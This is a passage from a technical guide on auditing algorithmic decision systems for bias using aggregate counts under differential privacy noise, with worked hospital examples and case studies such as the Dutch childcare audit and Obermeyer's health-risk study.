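| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | For each group: the four cells of the confusion matrix | True and false positive rates, and the gaps |
| Does a score mean the same thing in each group? | For each group and score band: number of people, sum of their scores, number who had the outcome | Outcome rate compared with average score |
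| Has a gap changed? | Any of the above, for each period | Change in each group's own rate |
| Do a few accounts get most of the exposure? | For each band of exposure: number of accounts, total exposure | Top share and Gini coefficient |

We can answer the third question, about calibration, crudely from the hospital table by treating "flagged" and "not flagged" as the two bands. Among flagged patients, 44% of group A and 43% of group B deteriorated, so a flag indicates about the same risk in both groups. Among unflagged patients, the rates were 3.6% and 6.4%, so a nurse who assumes an unflagged patient will not deteriorate will be wrong nearly twice as often about group B.

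Ten bands would show where on the scale the scores are inaccurate, but two groups can have different average scores within the same band. Suppose that in the band from 20% to 30%, most of group A scores close to 20% and most of group B close to 30%. A larger share of group B will then deteriorate even if every score is accurate. The query therefore includes the sum of the scores. Dividing it by the number of people gives the average predicted risk, which the auditor can compare with the actual rate in that group and band.

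Counts by score band also yield the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular measure of how well a score ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. If band k contains $p_k$ people with the outcome and $n_k$ without it, and $N_{<k}$ people without it are in lower bands, then

$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{PN}\sum_k p_k\left(N_{<k} + \tfrac{1}{2}n_k\right),$$

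where P and N are the total numbers of people with and without the outcome. The half comes from treating two people in the same band as tied.

A model with a high AUC can still miss many cases. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a Latin American country's model for finding children at risk. The model's reported AUC was 0.94, but at the threshold in use it detected only 73% of the children who ended up separated from their families. The paper attributes the high AUC to the rarity of separation. A large number of obviously safe children raises an AUC because they are easy to rank correctly, but rarity alone does not.

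The same audit found a higher predicted risk for indigenous children than for others (1.0 against 0.78), although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. That comparison alone can't establish bias, because it doesn't show how often children in each group were actually separated. The calibration query would provide those rates, but only if somebody had recorded indigenous status outside the model.

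### Change over time

To measure change, the auditor repeats the query for each period, and should ask for each group's rate as well as the ratio, because the ratio can fall even when neither rate does. In the Dutch childcare study by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the ratio between the rates at which the tax office checked recipients of foreign and Dutch origin fell from 1.94 in 2014 to 1.26 in 2018. It fell because the rate for people of Dutch origin rose from 11.03% to 18.33%, while the rate for people of foreign origin rose only slightly, from 21.38% to 23.02%.

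The two totals also cover slightly different checks, since one anti-fraud programme had ended by 2018. That hardly matters here, because the programme had reached only about 1% of the foreign-origin group in 2014. In other cases, a change of definition could account for an entire trend.

### Concentration of exposure

Bias in a recommender system may concern whose posts get seen, and a platform often has no reliable data on its users' race or sex. A team at Twitter therefore borrowed measures of income inequality from economics (Lazovich, 2022, *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*). One is the share of all impressions (views of a post) that goes to the top 1% of users. Another is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and 1 if one person gets everything.

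Neither requires a list of users. The platform adds up each author's impressions, sorts the authors into bands and releases two numbers per band. The figures below are invented.

| Impressions per author | Authors | Total impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| 100 to 9,999 | 900 | 720,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 100 | 8,100,000 |

The top 1% of authors got 90% of the impressions. For the Gini coefficient, let $F_k$ be the share of authors in band k and all lower bands, and $L_k$ the share of impressions those authors received, starting from $F_0 = L_0 = 0$. Then

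$$G \approx 1 - \sum_k (F_k - F_{k-1})(L_k + L_{k-1}),$$

which gives 0.960 for this table. The formula treats everyone in a band as equal, so the true value can only be higher. In this case it can't exceed 0.995, even if exposure within each band were as unequal as possible. The top 1% share is exact only because a band happens to begin at the top 1%, so the auditor should ask for boundaries at the percentiles they care about.

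On Twitter, the top 1% of users got almost 80% of impressions and almost 90% of quote tweets, which share a post with an added comment. Lazovich's team also split impressions by the algorithm that produced them. The top 1% got about 77% of impressions for posts from accounts the reader followed, and close to 99% for some kinds of suggested posts from other accounts.

This points to the suggestions as a source of inequality, but scarcity may explain part of the difference. If an algorithm shows only a few posts, most authors will get nothing from it however fairly it chooses. The result also depends on who counts as an author, because including a million dormant accounts would raise the Gini coefficient without changing what readers saw. These measures work without group labels, but they can't show who gets the least exposure.

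### Regression from sums

Tables become impractical once the auditor wants to hold several variables constant. Suppose group B's patients are older and stay on different wards. Splitting the hospital's eight cells by ten age bands and five wards would produce 400. The 120 group B patients who deteriorated would be spread over 50 combinations, an average of 2.4 patients in each, and a suppression threshold would remove most of those cells.

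Regression avoids this problem, and it doesn't need the records either. Linear regression finds the weights that best predict an outcome y from a set of variables X, using the formula

$$\hat\beta = (X^\mathsf{T}X)^{-1}X^\mathsf{T}y.$$

X has one row per patient, but the formula uses it only through $X^\mathsf{T}X$ and $X^\mathsf{T}y$. Each entry in $X^\mathsf{T}X$ is a sum, over all patients, of one variable multiplied by another, and each entry in $X^\mathsf{T}y$ is a sum of one variable multiplied by the outcome. The hospital can compute these sums and share them without releasing any patient's row.

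Take only the 1,020 patients who deteriorated, and let the outcome be 1 if the software flagged the patient and 0 if it didn't. The variables are a constant, which is 1 for everyone, and an indicator that is 1 for group B. Then

$$X^\mathsf{T}X = \begin{pmatrix}1020 & 120\\ 120 & 120\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\mathsf{T}y = \begin{pmatrix}696\\ 66\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat\beta = \begin{pmatrix}0.70\\ -0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

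The first weight is group A's true positive rate, and the second is the gap. So far this only reproduces the table. To adjust for age, the auditor needs four more sums: all ages, all squared ages, the ages of group B patients and the ages of flagged patients. A model with ten variables, including the constant, needs 65 numbers, however many patients the hospital has. The auditor can also use those numbers to fit any model with fewer of these variables, without another query.

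An auditor who has only the sums can't explore the data. If the software fails mainly with the very young and the very old, a straight-line age effect will miss this pattern, and the auditor will find it only if they had already included squared age as a variable. They also won't notice a patient whose age somebody typed as 480, which distorts every sum that involves age.

Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, has no such formula. A computer fits it by starting with a guess and improving it step by step. At each step it needs the gradient, which shows in which direction to move the weights:

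$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_i^\mathsf{T}\beta}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the current weights β assign to patient i. The gradient is again a set of sums, one per variable, so the auditor can send the weights to the hospital, receive the sums, adjust the weights and repeat.

In the hospital example, all weights start at zero, which gives each of the 1,020 patients a probability of one half. The first sum is 696 − 510 = 186 and the second, for group B, is 66 − 60 = 6. Both are positive, so both weights should go up at first. When the sums reach zero, the fitted probabilities are 70% for group A and 55% for group B. The final weight for group B is −0.65, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.52.

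A faster variant, Newton's method, also uses sums of products at each step and usually needs fewer than ten rounds. But each round is a new query and would use up more of a privacy budget, whereas linear regression needs only one round. With remote execution, the auditor's code can run all the rounds on the hospital's server and return only the final weights.

### Statistical queries and their limits

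Both regressions are special cases of a general idea that the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1993). A learning algorithm normally receives examples, each consisting of some attributes x and a label y. In Kearns's statistical query model it never receives any. It submits a function q that turns any example into a number between 0 and 1, along with a tolerance τ, and gets back a value v that is close to the average of q:

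$$|v - \mathbb{E}[q(x,y)]| \le \tau.$$

An auditor's query has the same form. If q is 1 for a group B patient who deteriorated without a flag and 0 for everyone else, then v is the approximate share of such patients. The tolerance allows for sampling error, rounding and noise. Kearns was concerned with wrong labels rather than privacy, and he proved that any algorithm that learns from such queries can also learn from examples when some are randomly mislabelled.

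Many methods in statistics and machine learning use the data only through averages, so an auditor limited to aggregates can do far more than compare rates. These methods include regression and standard ways to build decision trees, cluster records and train neural networks.

Parity functions are the standard example of something statistical queries can't learn efficiently. A parity function takes a hidden subset of yes-or-no attributes and returns 1 if an odd number of them are "yes". Suppose, for example, that an agency has 400 claimants, with 100 in each combination of man or woman and under or over 50. Its system flags every woman under 50 and every man over 50, but nobody else. The flag rate is 50% for women, for men, for the under-50s and for the over-50s, so the pattern shows up only in a table that combines sex and age.

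With two attributes, the auditor requests the combined table. With 30, there are about a billion possible subsets, and if the combinations are equally common, a table that omits even one of the relevant attributes shows 50% everywhere. Cleverer queries don't help much, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so no query can fit more than a small fraction of them noticeably better than chance. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, where τ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, each answer rules out at most 10,000 candidates, so the auditor could need more than 100,000 queries.

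Someone with the records could solve the same puzzle almost at once. Each record gives one equation about which attributes are in the subset, and slightly more than 30 records are usually enough to solve for all of them. (This shortcut fails if some of the labels are wrong.)

Real systems rarely behave like parity functions. If a system wrongly flags women over 50, the rates for all women and for all over-50s will normally rise as well, and the auditor can locate the problem by splitting those groups further. This fails only when effects cancel out, as they nearly did in the hospital's selection rates. Records still have an advantage, because a computer can search them for a pattern nobody has suggested. Holstege and colleagues ran a similar search when they re-audited the Dutch student grant algorithm with a tool for detecting bias without demographic data.

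### The Dutch childcare audit, rebuilt from counts

An auditor could have calculated the childcare study's published results from counts. The study had a row for each of the 527,838 people who received the benefit in 2014 and the 664,036 who received it in 2018, but it reported only percentages, odds ratios and confidence intervals.

We can check this with the 2018 figures. According to the study, 12,001 recipients, or 1.81% of the total, were on the tax office's fraud register. The shares were 1.27% for people of Dutch origin and 4.77% for those of foreign origin, so the foreign-origin group must have made up about 15% of recipients, or roughly 102,000 people. Applying the published checking rates to groups of this size gives an odds ratio of 1.33, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 1.35, exactly as the study reports.

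A query could also have used the study's definition of foreign origin, which covered anyone with a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, and anyone who had received a Dutch citizen number through immigration since 1989. Queries could also have reproduced the study's attempts to explain the gap, which split recipients by sex, number of children and type of childcare. The gap persisted in every subgroup. The researchers called this a first rough analysis, and it lacks an obvious split by benefit amount. One type of check selected people because their benefit was large, but the researchers hadn't requested the amount. In an aggregate-only audit, one more query would have produced a table by benefit size and origin.

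A study of this kind could therefore work without individual records. The researchers couldn't use confusion matrices because they had no data on who was actually entitled to the benefit, so they could compare how often the tax office selected people but not how often it was wrong. That was sufficient under European case law on indirect discrimination, which treats comparing the percentages affected in each group, an aggregate measure, as the best method.

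One result would have been hard to obtain without reading officials' notes. The tax office labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. In 2014 it gave this label to 3.25% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.48% of those of Dutch origin. Officials typed the label by hand into a notes field, with no standard wording, so the figures depend on a text search that may have missed some cases and wrongly included others. An auditor could have submitted such a search as code, but could hardly have judged how well it worked without reading some of the notes.

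The totals were more useful to the parents than individual records. Parents who managed to see their own files could often tell that the tax office had started checking them, but not why, according to *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a College voor de Rechten van de Mens summary of the study. A single file can't show that officials selected one group more often than another.

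The totals helped because they had raised a legal presumption. By November 2024 the institute had published six rulings on individual complaints, all of which found unlawful indirect discrimination, according to the parliamentary questions and answers in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Heite and Achahbar, 2024). The agency had failed to show that its harsh approach was necessary, and in the most recent case it no longer disputed the point.

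None of the six found direct discrimination by race, which would have meant that the agency treated a parent differently because of their origin. The study's rates couldn't settle that question, since they would look the same whether the risk model used nationality itself or something correlated with it. The Dutch data protection authority found in a separate investigation that the model did use nationality, and judged this to be discriminatory processing of data, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) recounts.

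### Obermeyer's health-risk audit as two queries

The Dutch researchers knew which comparison to make because parents had already complained about it. Obermeyer and colleagues had no such lead in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by how much their treatment was likely to cost, and the researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. As queries, the core of their audit would be:

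```
SELECT race, score_band, COUNT(*), SUM(cost)
FROM patients GROUP BY race, score_band;

SELECT race, score_band, COUNT(*), SUM(chronic_conditions)
FROM patients GROUP BY race, score_band;
```

Dividing each sum by the count gives an average for each race and score band. The software does well on the first query, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. It does badly on the second, because at the programme's cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so accurate predictions of cost made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

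Aggregates would therefore have been enough to prove the bias. An auditor without records might not have thought of the second query, but documentation would have been more useful for that than records. An auditor who reads that the score predicts cost, and that hospitals use it to find the sickest patients, can see without any records that cost and sickness are different, and ask for a measure of health.

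On the other hand, the auditor has to know that a measure of health exists. The software's developer might hold only scores and costs, and somebody must construct a count of chronic conditions from diagnosis codes. Obermeyer's team could also try other measures, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, to check that the gap wasn't just a result of how doctors record diagnoses. Because they had the records, testing another measure took little extra work. An auditor who has to justify each query, and perhaps use up part of a privacy budget on it, is more likely to stop after the first result, particularly if it is reassuring and uses the outcome the developer chose.

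An auditor today would probably ask the second question, because Obermeyer's paper made the problem famous. Auditors have no such guide to flaws that nobody has described yet. They can partly make up for this by listing, before seeing any results, every outcome that the score might be standing in for, and requesting all of them by score band. Each outcome adds only one sum per cell. In the invented hospital, "deteriorated" might turn out to mean "moved to intensive care". If doctors move group B patients less readily, the table would leave out some of the patients the software missed, so the auditor should also ask for deaths within 30 days.

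## How much noise and how small a sample an audit can bear

A hospital's counts would change from year to year even if its software stayed the same, because different patients would fall ill. This variation is called sampling error. If the hospital also adds random noise to protect patients' privacy, the auditor has to allow for both.

The two errors are independent, so their variances add up. (A variance is the average squared error, and its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of the error.) Take the true positive rate r in a group where n patients deteriorated. Suppose each patient appears once in the data, and the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the flagged and the missed counts. Then

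$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)\approx \underbrace{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{r^2+(1-r)^2}{n^2}}_{\text{privacy noise}}.$$

Laplace noise of scale 1/ε has a variance of 2/ε². If r is the share of n patients who were flagged rather than missed, one extra patient in the flagged count raises r by about (1 − r)/n, and one extra in the missed count lowers it by about r/n. When the noise in the two counts is independent, it therefore adds a variance of about (2/ε²) × ((1 − r)² + r²)/n² to the rate. For a gap between two groups, the auditor adds the variances of both rates.

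In group B, where 120 patients deteriorated, sampling error is typically 4.5 points. The noise adds an error of 0.8 points at ε = 1 but 8.4 points at ε = 0.1. This is what happens to the 15-point gap between the groups:

| ε | Noise scale per cell | 95% interval around the gap | Smallest gap the audit would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | ±9.4 points | 13 points |
| 1 | 1 | ±9.5 | 14 |
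| 0.5 | 2 | ±10.0 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 5 | ±12.5 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | ±19.1 | 27 |

At ε = 1 the noise makes almost no difference. The finding is lost below about ε = 0.14, and at ε = 0.1 the interval is 15 ± 19, which includes zero. Even at ε = 0.1, the same table still gives the gap in false positive rates to within 3.5 points, because group B's rate is calculated over the 880 patients who did not deteriorate.

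The last column shows the gap that an audit would detect four times out of five, which is about 2.8 standard errors. An auditor can calculate this gap before sending a query, using rough guesses at the group sizes and rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, calls the region below this limit a "no-power zone". A finding of "no significant gap" at ε = 0.1 rules out very little, because the audit would often miss a 20-point gap.

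An auditor who ignores the noise will report intervals that are too narrow. At ε = 0.1, a reported 95% interval of ±9.4 would contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. The mistake matters less at higher ε. In simulations from *Differentially private ratio statistics* (Shoham and Ligett, 2025), with ε = 1 and 200 people per group, intervals that ignored the noise contained the true ratio 93.3% of the time.

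The auditor also needs to know the noise scale, because organisations define ε in different ways. The calculation above defines ε in terms of adding or removing one person, which changes one cell. Some organisations define it in terms of changing one person's record, which can lower one cell and raise another, so each cell gets noise of scale 2/ε. With that definition, the hospital's interval would already be ±19 at ε = 0.2.

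### The smaller group sets the limit

Group B accounts for 98% of the noise variance in the gap, so more data on group A would do little to reduce the noise, just as it does little to reduce sampling error. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly measures an audit's sample size by the smaller of the two groups.

More data on group B reduces both sampling error and the error from noise. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, point out that the standard error from sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the error from noise in proportion to 1/n. At ε = 0.1, using two years of hospital data instead of one would narrow the interval from ±19 to about ±11, making the gap visible again.

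For a rate near 50%, the two errors are equal when the group has about 4/ε² people. That is 4 people at ε = 1, 400 at ε = 0.1 and 40,000 at ε = 0.01. Rarer events need larger groups, and for a rate of 5% the figure is about 38/ε², or 3,800 people at ε = 0.1.

Shoham and Ligett conclude that privacy noise is a problem only where sampling error is already a problem. This is a good guide at the values they tested, from ε = 0.5 to 2, but not at much smaller ones. At ε = 0.1, for example, noise hid a gap that was clear in the hospital's exact counts.

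When a group has only a few dozen people, the formula becomes unreliable because it assumes bell-shaped errors. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a standard large-sample test for big groups and, for small groups, a Bayesian test that simulates the range of rates compatible with the counts. If the counts include privacy noise, the auditor would have to account for it in either test.

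### Simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues

Zaccour and colleagues tested how much noise an audit can bear using two public datasets from the United States. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the task is to predict who has public health insurance.

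The researchers trained a model on 70% of each dataset and audited it for racial disparities on the other 30%, repeating this over 100 random splits. They compared selection rates on the parole data and measured the average gap in true and false positive rates on the insurance data. The models showed fairly little disparity, so the researchers also made strongly biased versions by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

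A simulated auditor then received one of three levels of access: noisy confusion matrices, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without them, in which case the auditor had to train a copy of the model. The auditor could err by seeing a disparity where none existed, missing a real one, or identifying the wrong group as disadvantaged.

With more than 5,000 records, the noisy matrices supported a reliable conclusion at ε = 0.05. With 1,000 records, the auditor needed an ε of about 0.5. At these thresholds an auditor would probably reach the right verdict, but the estimated gap could still be imprecise. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.5, only 8% of estimates for the strongly biased insurance model fell within the range calculated from the full audit data. Most of that loss of precision came from the smaller sample. Even without noise, a sample of about 2,000 records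 produced an estimate within the range only 20% of the time.

The thresholds also depend on how the records are divided between groups. The hospital's gap disappeared even with 10,000 patients and ε = 0.1, twice the level that sufficed for 5,000 records, because the gap depended on 120 people. In contrast, the parole data split almost evenly between Black and white people, and the minority in the insurance data numbered more than 45,000. Zaccour and colleagues warn that narrow groups, such as combinations of race and sex, would need more data or less noise.

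### Why poor records can be worse than noisy totals

The auditors with individual records often did worse because the researchers had degraded those records in ways that organisations might, either to protect privacy or through carelessness.

Giving the auditor fewer records made the estimates erratic. When the true gap in the parole model was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed a gap in the wrong direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. Sampling error alone should cause this in only about 1% of samples of 1,000. The other errors presumably arose because each repetition also used a new training set and resampled the results, so the simulation may exaggerate the risk for an auditor examining one fixed model.

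Removing columns did no harm if the records came with the model's predictions. But if the auditor had to run the model, the insurance audit became unreliable after losing two or three of the least important columns, and the parole audit after losing five to seven. For the strongly biased models, missing columns made the disparity look smaller than it was. When even 1% of the values in the five most important columns were blank for the disadvantaged group, the share of estimates within the expected range fell to 72% on average.

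Synthetic data was the worst option. A generator learns the patterns in real records and produces similar artificial ones, so an organisation can share records that describe no real person. Of the four generators the researchers tried, PrivBayes made every model look fair, even those with an extreme bias. The other three always captured only part of the difference.

Noise in a table averages zero and has a known size, so the auditor can widen the interval to allow for it. The error in the synthetic data biased the result towards "no disparity" by an amount the auditor could not know. Given the choice, an auditor should therefore prefer a noisy confusion matrix computed from all the real records to a synthetic dataset, even though the dataset looks much more detailed.

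The comparison favours the matrices in one respect, because the simulated organisation computed them honestly from complete data. A table computed from records full of gaps would have the same flaws as the records, and the auditor would be less likely to notice them.

### How suppressed cells bias totals

Small cells can also mislead when the organisation withholds them. Suppose the hospital adds no noise but splits the 120 group B patients into ten age bands and withholds any count below 10.

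| | Count in each age band, largest first | Total | Visible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15, 13, 11, 10, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 66 | 49 |
| Missed | 12, 11, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 54 | 23 |

An auditor who adds up the visible cells gets a true positive rate of 68% (49 of 72) instead of 55%. Group A has 900 such patients, so the hospital withholds few if any of its cells, and its rate stays close to 70%. The gap almost disappears because the missed patients were spread more thinly across cells than the flagged ones.

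The auditor can avoid this by requesting the hospital-wide total as a separate query. If the hospital refuses, the auditor can still calculate bounds. Each hidden cell is between 0 and 9, so the true rate is between 34% and 82%, and the auditor can't narrow that range using the visible cells alone.

Facebook's data on shared links shows this bias on a large scale. In 2020 the company gave researchers figures on 38 million web addresses. It added noise to the counts of views, clicks and shares, and left out any address that fewer than about 100 users had shared publicly. *Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the data for December 2018 with a representative panel of American internet users. Fake news sites received 10% of clicks in Facebook's data but 2.5% in the panel.

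The threshold was the likely cause. Facebook's data included 84% of the fake news links that panel members had clicked on, 50% of the other news links, and 23% of the links that weren't news, such as shops and games. When the researchers removed the missing links from the panel's clicks too, the fake news share rose from 2.5% to 7%. Facebook later corrected a separate error in its data, and its figure also became 7%, according to the team's *Addendum to: Research note* (2022). The threshold had therefore nearly tripled the apparent share of fake news. The noise did no comparable harm, because positive and negative errors cancel out when a researcher adds up millions of cells.

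Combining noise with a threshold creates a different bias. *Privacy and Bias Analysis of Disclosure Avoidance Systems* (2023) notes that ordinary suppression does not satisfy differential privacy and proposes adding noise before applying the threshold, which does but leaves a similar bias. The US Census Bureau does something like this in some of its detailed population tables. *SafeTab-P* (2025) explains that the published counts are too high on average, especially for the smallest groups.

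For example, suppose the true count is 10, the noise scale is 10 and the threshold is 15. The organisation publishes the count only if the noise is at least +5, which occurs 30% of the time. Published counts then average 25. An auditor who sees a published count just above a threshold should suspect that it is too high.

### How noisy denominators bias ratios

Noise that averages zero in a count still biases a rate calculated by dividing by that count. Suppose a group of 20 people files 10 complaints, a rate of 0.5 per person. If noise changes the reported group size to 10 or 30 with equal probability, the calculated rate is 1.0 or 0.33. The average is 0.67, which is too high because undercounting the group raises the rate more than overcounting it by the same amount lowers it.

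Shoham and Ligett derived a formula for this bias when each count gets noise of scale 2/ε. They call the bias negligible once ε times the denominator exceeds 10, but that threshold seems too low. At ε = 1, their formula gives an upward bias of about 15% for a denominator of 10 and 2.4% for a denominator of 20, so requiring a product of at least 20 is safer.

This problem barely affects the hospital's true positive rates. The flagged patients are part of the denominator, so an error in their number changes both the numerator and the denominator. Even at ε = 0.1, the bias in group B's rate is only about 0.1 points. The risk is greater when an auditor divides one group's rate by another's, or divides a sum such as total cost by a small noisy count.

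In their later paper, Shoham and Ligett tested ratios on data from well-known medical studies. In one trial, 104 of 11,037 people who took aspirin had a heart attack, compared with 189 of 11,034 who took a placebo. The risk ratio is 0.55, and noise at ε = 0.5 increased the width of its confidence interval only from 0.26 to 0.30. In a tuberculosis trial with 107 patients, the average width grew from 0.46 to 141.

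That second result looks worse than it is because a few extreme intervals inflate the average. The interval should have been about 1 wide in nearly all of the 100,000 simulated releases, but in a handful of them the noise reduced a count of 38 to almost nothing. The published widths also match noise of scale 2/ε, although the scale stated in the paper is 1/ε. With the stated scale, the interval at ε = 0.5 would average about 0.67. An auditor who gets an extremely wide interval should check whether noise has pushed a denominator towards zero, and compare the rates by subtraction instead.

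Bias in a denominator doesn't always harm minorities. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) examined surveys planned with noisy population counts. The bias was again positive and largest for small groups, but in that setting stronger privacy reduced unfairness towards minorities.

### Querying a platform's relevance scores

The hospital's auditor can't make group B any larger, but an auditor of a social media platform might be able to choose the people in the test and so make both groups as large as necessary. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023) propose an audit of this kind in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*. The auditor asks for the platform's relevance scores, which predict how likely each user is to engage with a post or an ad, instead of counting who saw an ad. Those counts also depend on rival advertisers'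 bids and on who was online, which largely don't affect the scores.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the platform favours men when it delivers an ad for an engineering job. The auditor recruits qualified men and women who agree to take part, then uploads the ad and a list of accounts for each group. The platform calculates a score for every person, holding factors such as the time of day constant. For each group, it counts how many people received each score, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count, and returns the result. The auditor never sees an individual's score or how the platform calculated it. The auditor then compares the share of men and the share of women who received each score, and treats the system as fair if the two shares differ by no more than a tolerance α at every score.

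With |A| groups, |Y| possible scores and an accepted error probability of δ, exact counts would require

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||Y|}{\delta}$$

people in each group. With noise, the requirement becomes

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{3|A||Y|}{\delta}.$$

To judge a gap of α between two groups, the auditor must know each group's share to within α/2. The proof splits this margin equally between sampling error and noise, so sampling error must stay below α/4. Halving the permitted sampling error takes four times as many people, which raises the leading constant in the sample-size formula from 2 to 8. Noise also adds another way to fail, which changes the 2 inside the formula's logarithm to a 3. Together, these changes raise the sample size by a factor of about 4 in typical cases, and never by more than 4 ln 3/ln 2 ≈ 6.34. In the paper's example, with two groups, 100 possible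 scores, a tolerance of 20 points and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 1,879 people per group with noise and 450 without it.

The factor of 4 comes mostly from splitting the margin evenly, which makes the proof simple. The result holds for any ε above α/2 (0.1 in this example), but noise at ε = 1 is far weaker than at 0.1 and doesn't need half the margin. If the auditor gives it a smaller share, about 650 people per group are enough at ε = 1, which is 1.4 times the number needed without noise.

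The choice of tolerance matters more than the privacy noise. To detect gaps of 5 points instead of 20, the auditor would need about 30,000 people per group with noise and 7,200 without. A tolerance of 20 points is very loose when there are 100 possible scores. Suppose every man scores above 50 and every woman 50 or below, with each group spread evenly over its half of the scale. Each score then goes to 2% of one group and none of the other, so the largest gap is 2 points and this blatantly biased system passes. Imana and colleagues also give a version for continuous scores that compares the share of each group above each score, which would detect this bias. An auditor should use that version or ask for the scores to be grouped into a few broad bands.

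Imana and colleagues assume that the platform cooperates honestly and scores the volunteers with the same model it uses for everyone else. They argue that legal penalties and reputational risk make this assumption reasonable, but their method can't detect cheating. They also assume that the volunteers are a random sample of their groups and that the auditor knows who is qualified. They present a design and a proof but no trial on a working platform, and they leave open how to divide a privacy budget among repeated audits of the same people.

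### Dividing the budget

Suppose the hospital allows a total ε of 1. If the auditor uses all of it on one table, the interval around the gap is ±9.5 points. If they spread it evenly over ten tables about the same patients, each gets an ε of 0.1 and an interval of ±19 points, so the auditor couldn't establish a gap of 15 points from any of them.

Dividing the budget unevenly works better. Giving the most important table half of the budget widens its interval only from ±9.5 to ±10.0 and leaves the other half for everything else. Before deciding what else to ask, the auditor can use the variance formula to find the lowest ε needed to answer the main question.

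Tables about different people can each use the full privacy budget. Each patient stays on one ward, so the hospital can release a table for every ward at ε = 1 and still use only 1 in total. A finer breakdown still makes totals less accurate, because each cell has its own noise, which accumulates when the cells are added. If the hospital splits its table by ten age bands and five wards, every hospital-wide count becomes a sum of 50 noisy cells, and the interval around the overall gap grows to ±15, just wide enough that the auditor can no longer conclude there is a gap. With only the five wards, it would be ±10.1. The auditor should therefore choose the coarsest categories that still answer the question, for instance two age bands instead of ten.

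### Many comparisons

An auditor who tests 20 independent gaps at the usual 95% confidence level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the system treats everyone alike. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) counts k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k groups, so ten groups produce 45.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons. At ε = 1, a gap as large as the hospital's would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time, so it remains significant among 24 comparisons but not among 45. Comparing each of ten groups with everybody else, instead of with each other group, would reduce the number of comparisons from 45 to ten.

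Auditors have good reason to write down their hypotheses before the first query. An auditor who has committed to one main comparison, such as the true positive rates of groups A and B, can test it at the full 5% significance level and apply the correction for multiple comparisons to the rest. The auditor should also specify in advance the outcome, the groups, the period and the smallest gap that would matter, since changing any of these after seeing an answer counts as another comparison.

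A correction for multiple comparisons adds little difficulty if the groups are large. The formula from Imana and colleagues already includes one, because it covers every group and every score at once. The number of groups appears only inside the logarithm, so going from 2 groups to 20 raises the requirement from 1,879 people per group to about 2,340. But the total rises from under 4,000 people to nearly 47,000, because each group needs its own sample.

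### How noise can prevent overfitting

The Bonferroni correction works when the auditor can list the comparisons in advance, but not when the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers, because nobody can count all the questions the auditor might have asked if the answers had been different. Statisticians call this adaptive querying, and it can produce convincing evidence of a bias that doesn't exist.

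Suppose an agency flags half of its 1,000 claimants by tossing a coin. An auditor asks about 101 irrelevant yes-or-no traits, such as whether a claimant's house number is even. By chance, one answer to each question will be slightly more common among the flagged than among the rest. The auditor defines a "risk profile" as having more than half of those answers. With one last query, the auditor finds that the system flagged about 60% of the people who fit the profile and 40% of the others. The standard interval around this 20-point gap is only ±6 points, yet the gap would probably all but disappear with next month's coin tosses.

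Noise makes such a profile much harder to build. If the agency adds Laplace noise of scale 100 to each cell in the trait tables, the noise is far larger than the chance differences, so the auditor's notes on which answer is more common are nearly random. The resulting profile would have a true gap of about 2 points among these claimants, instead of 20.

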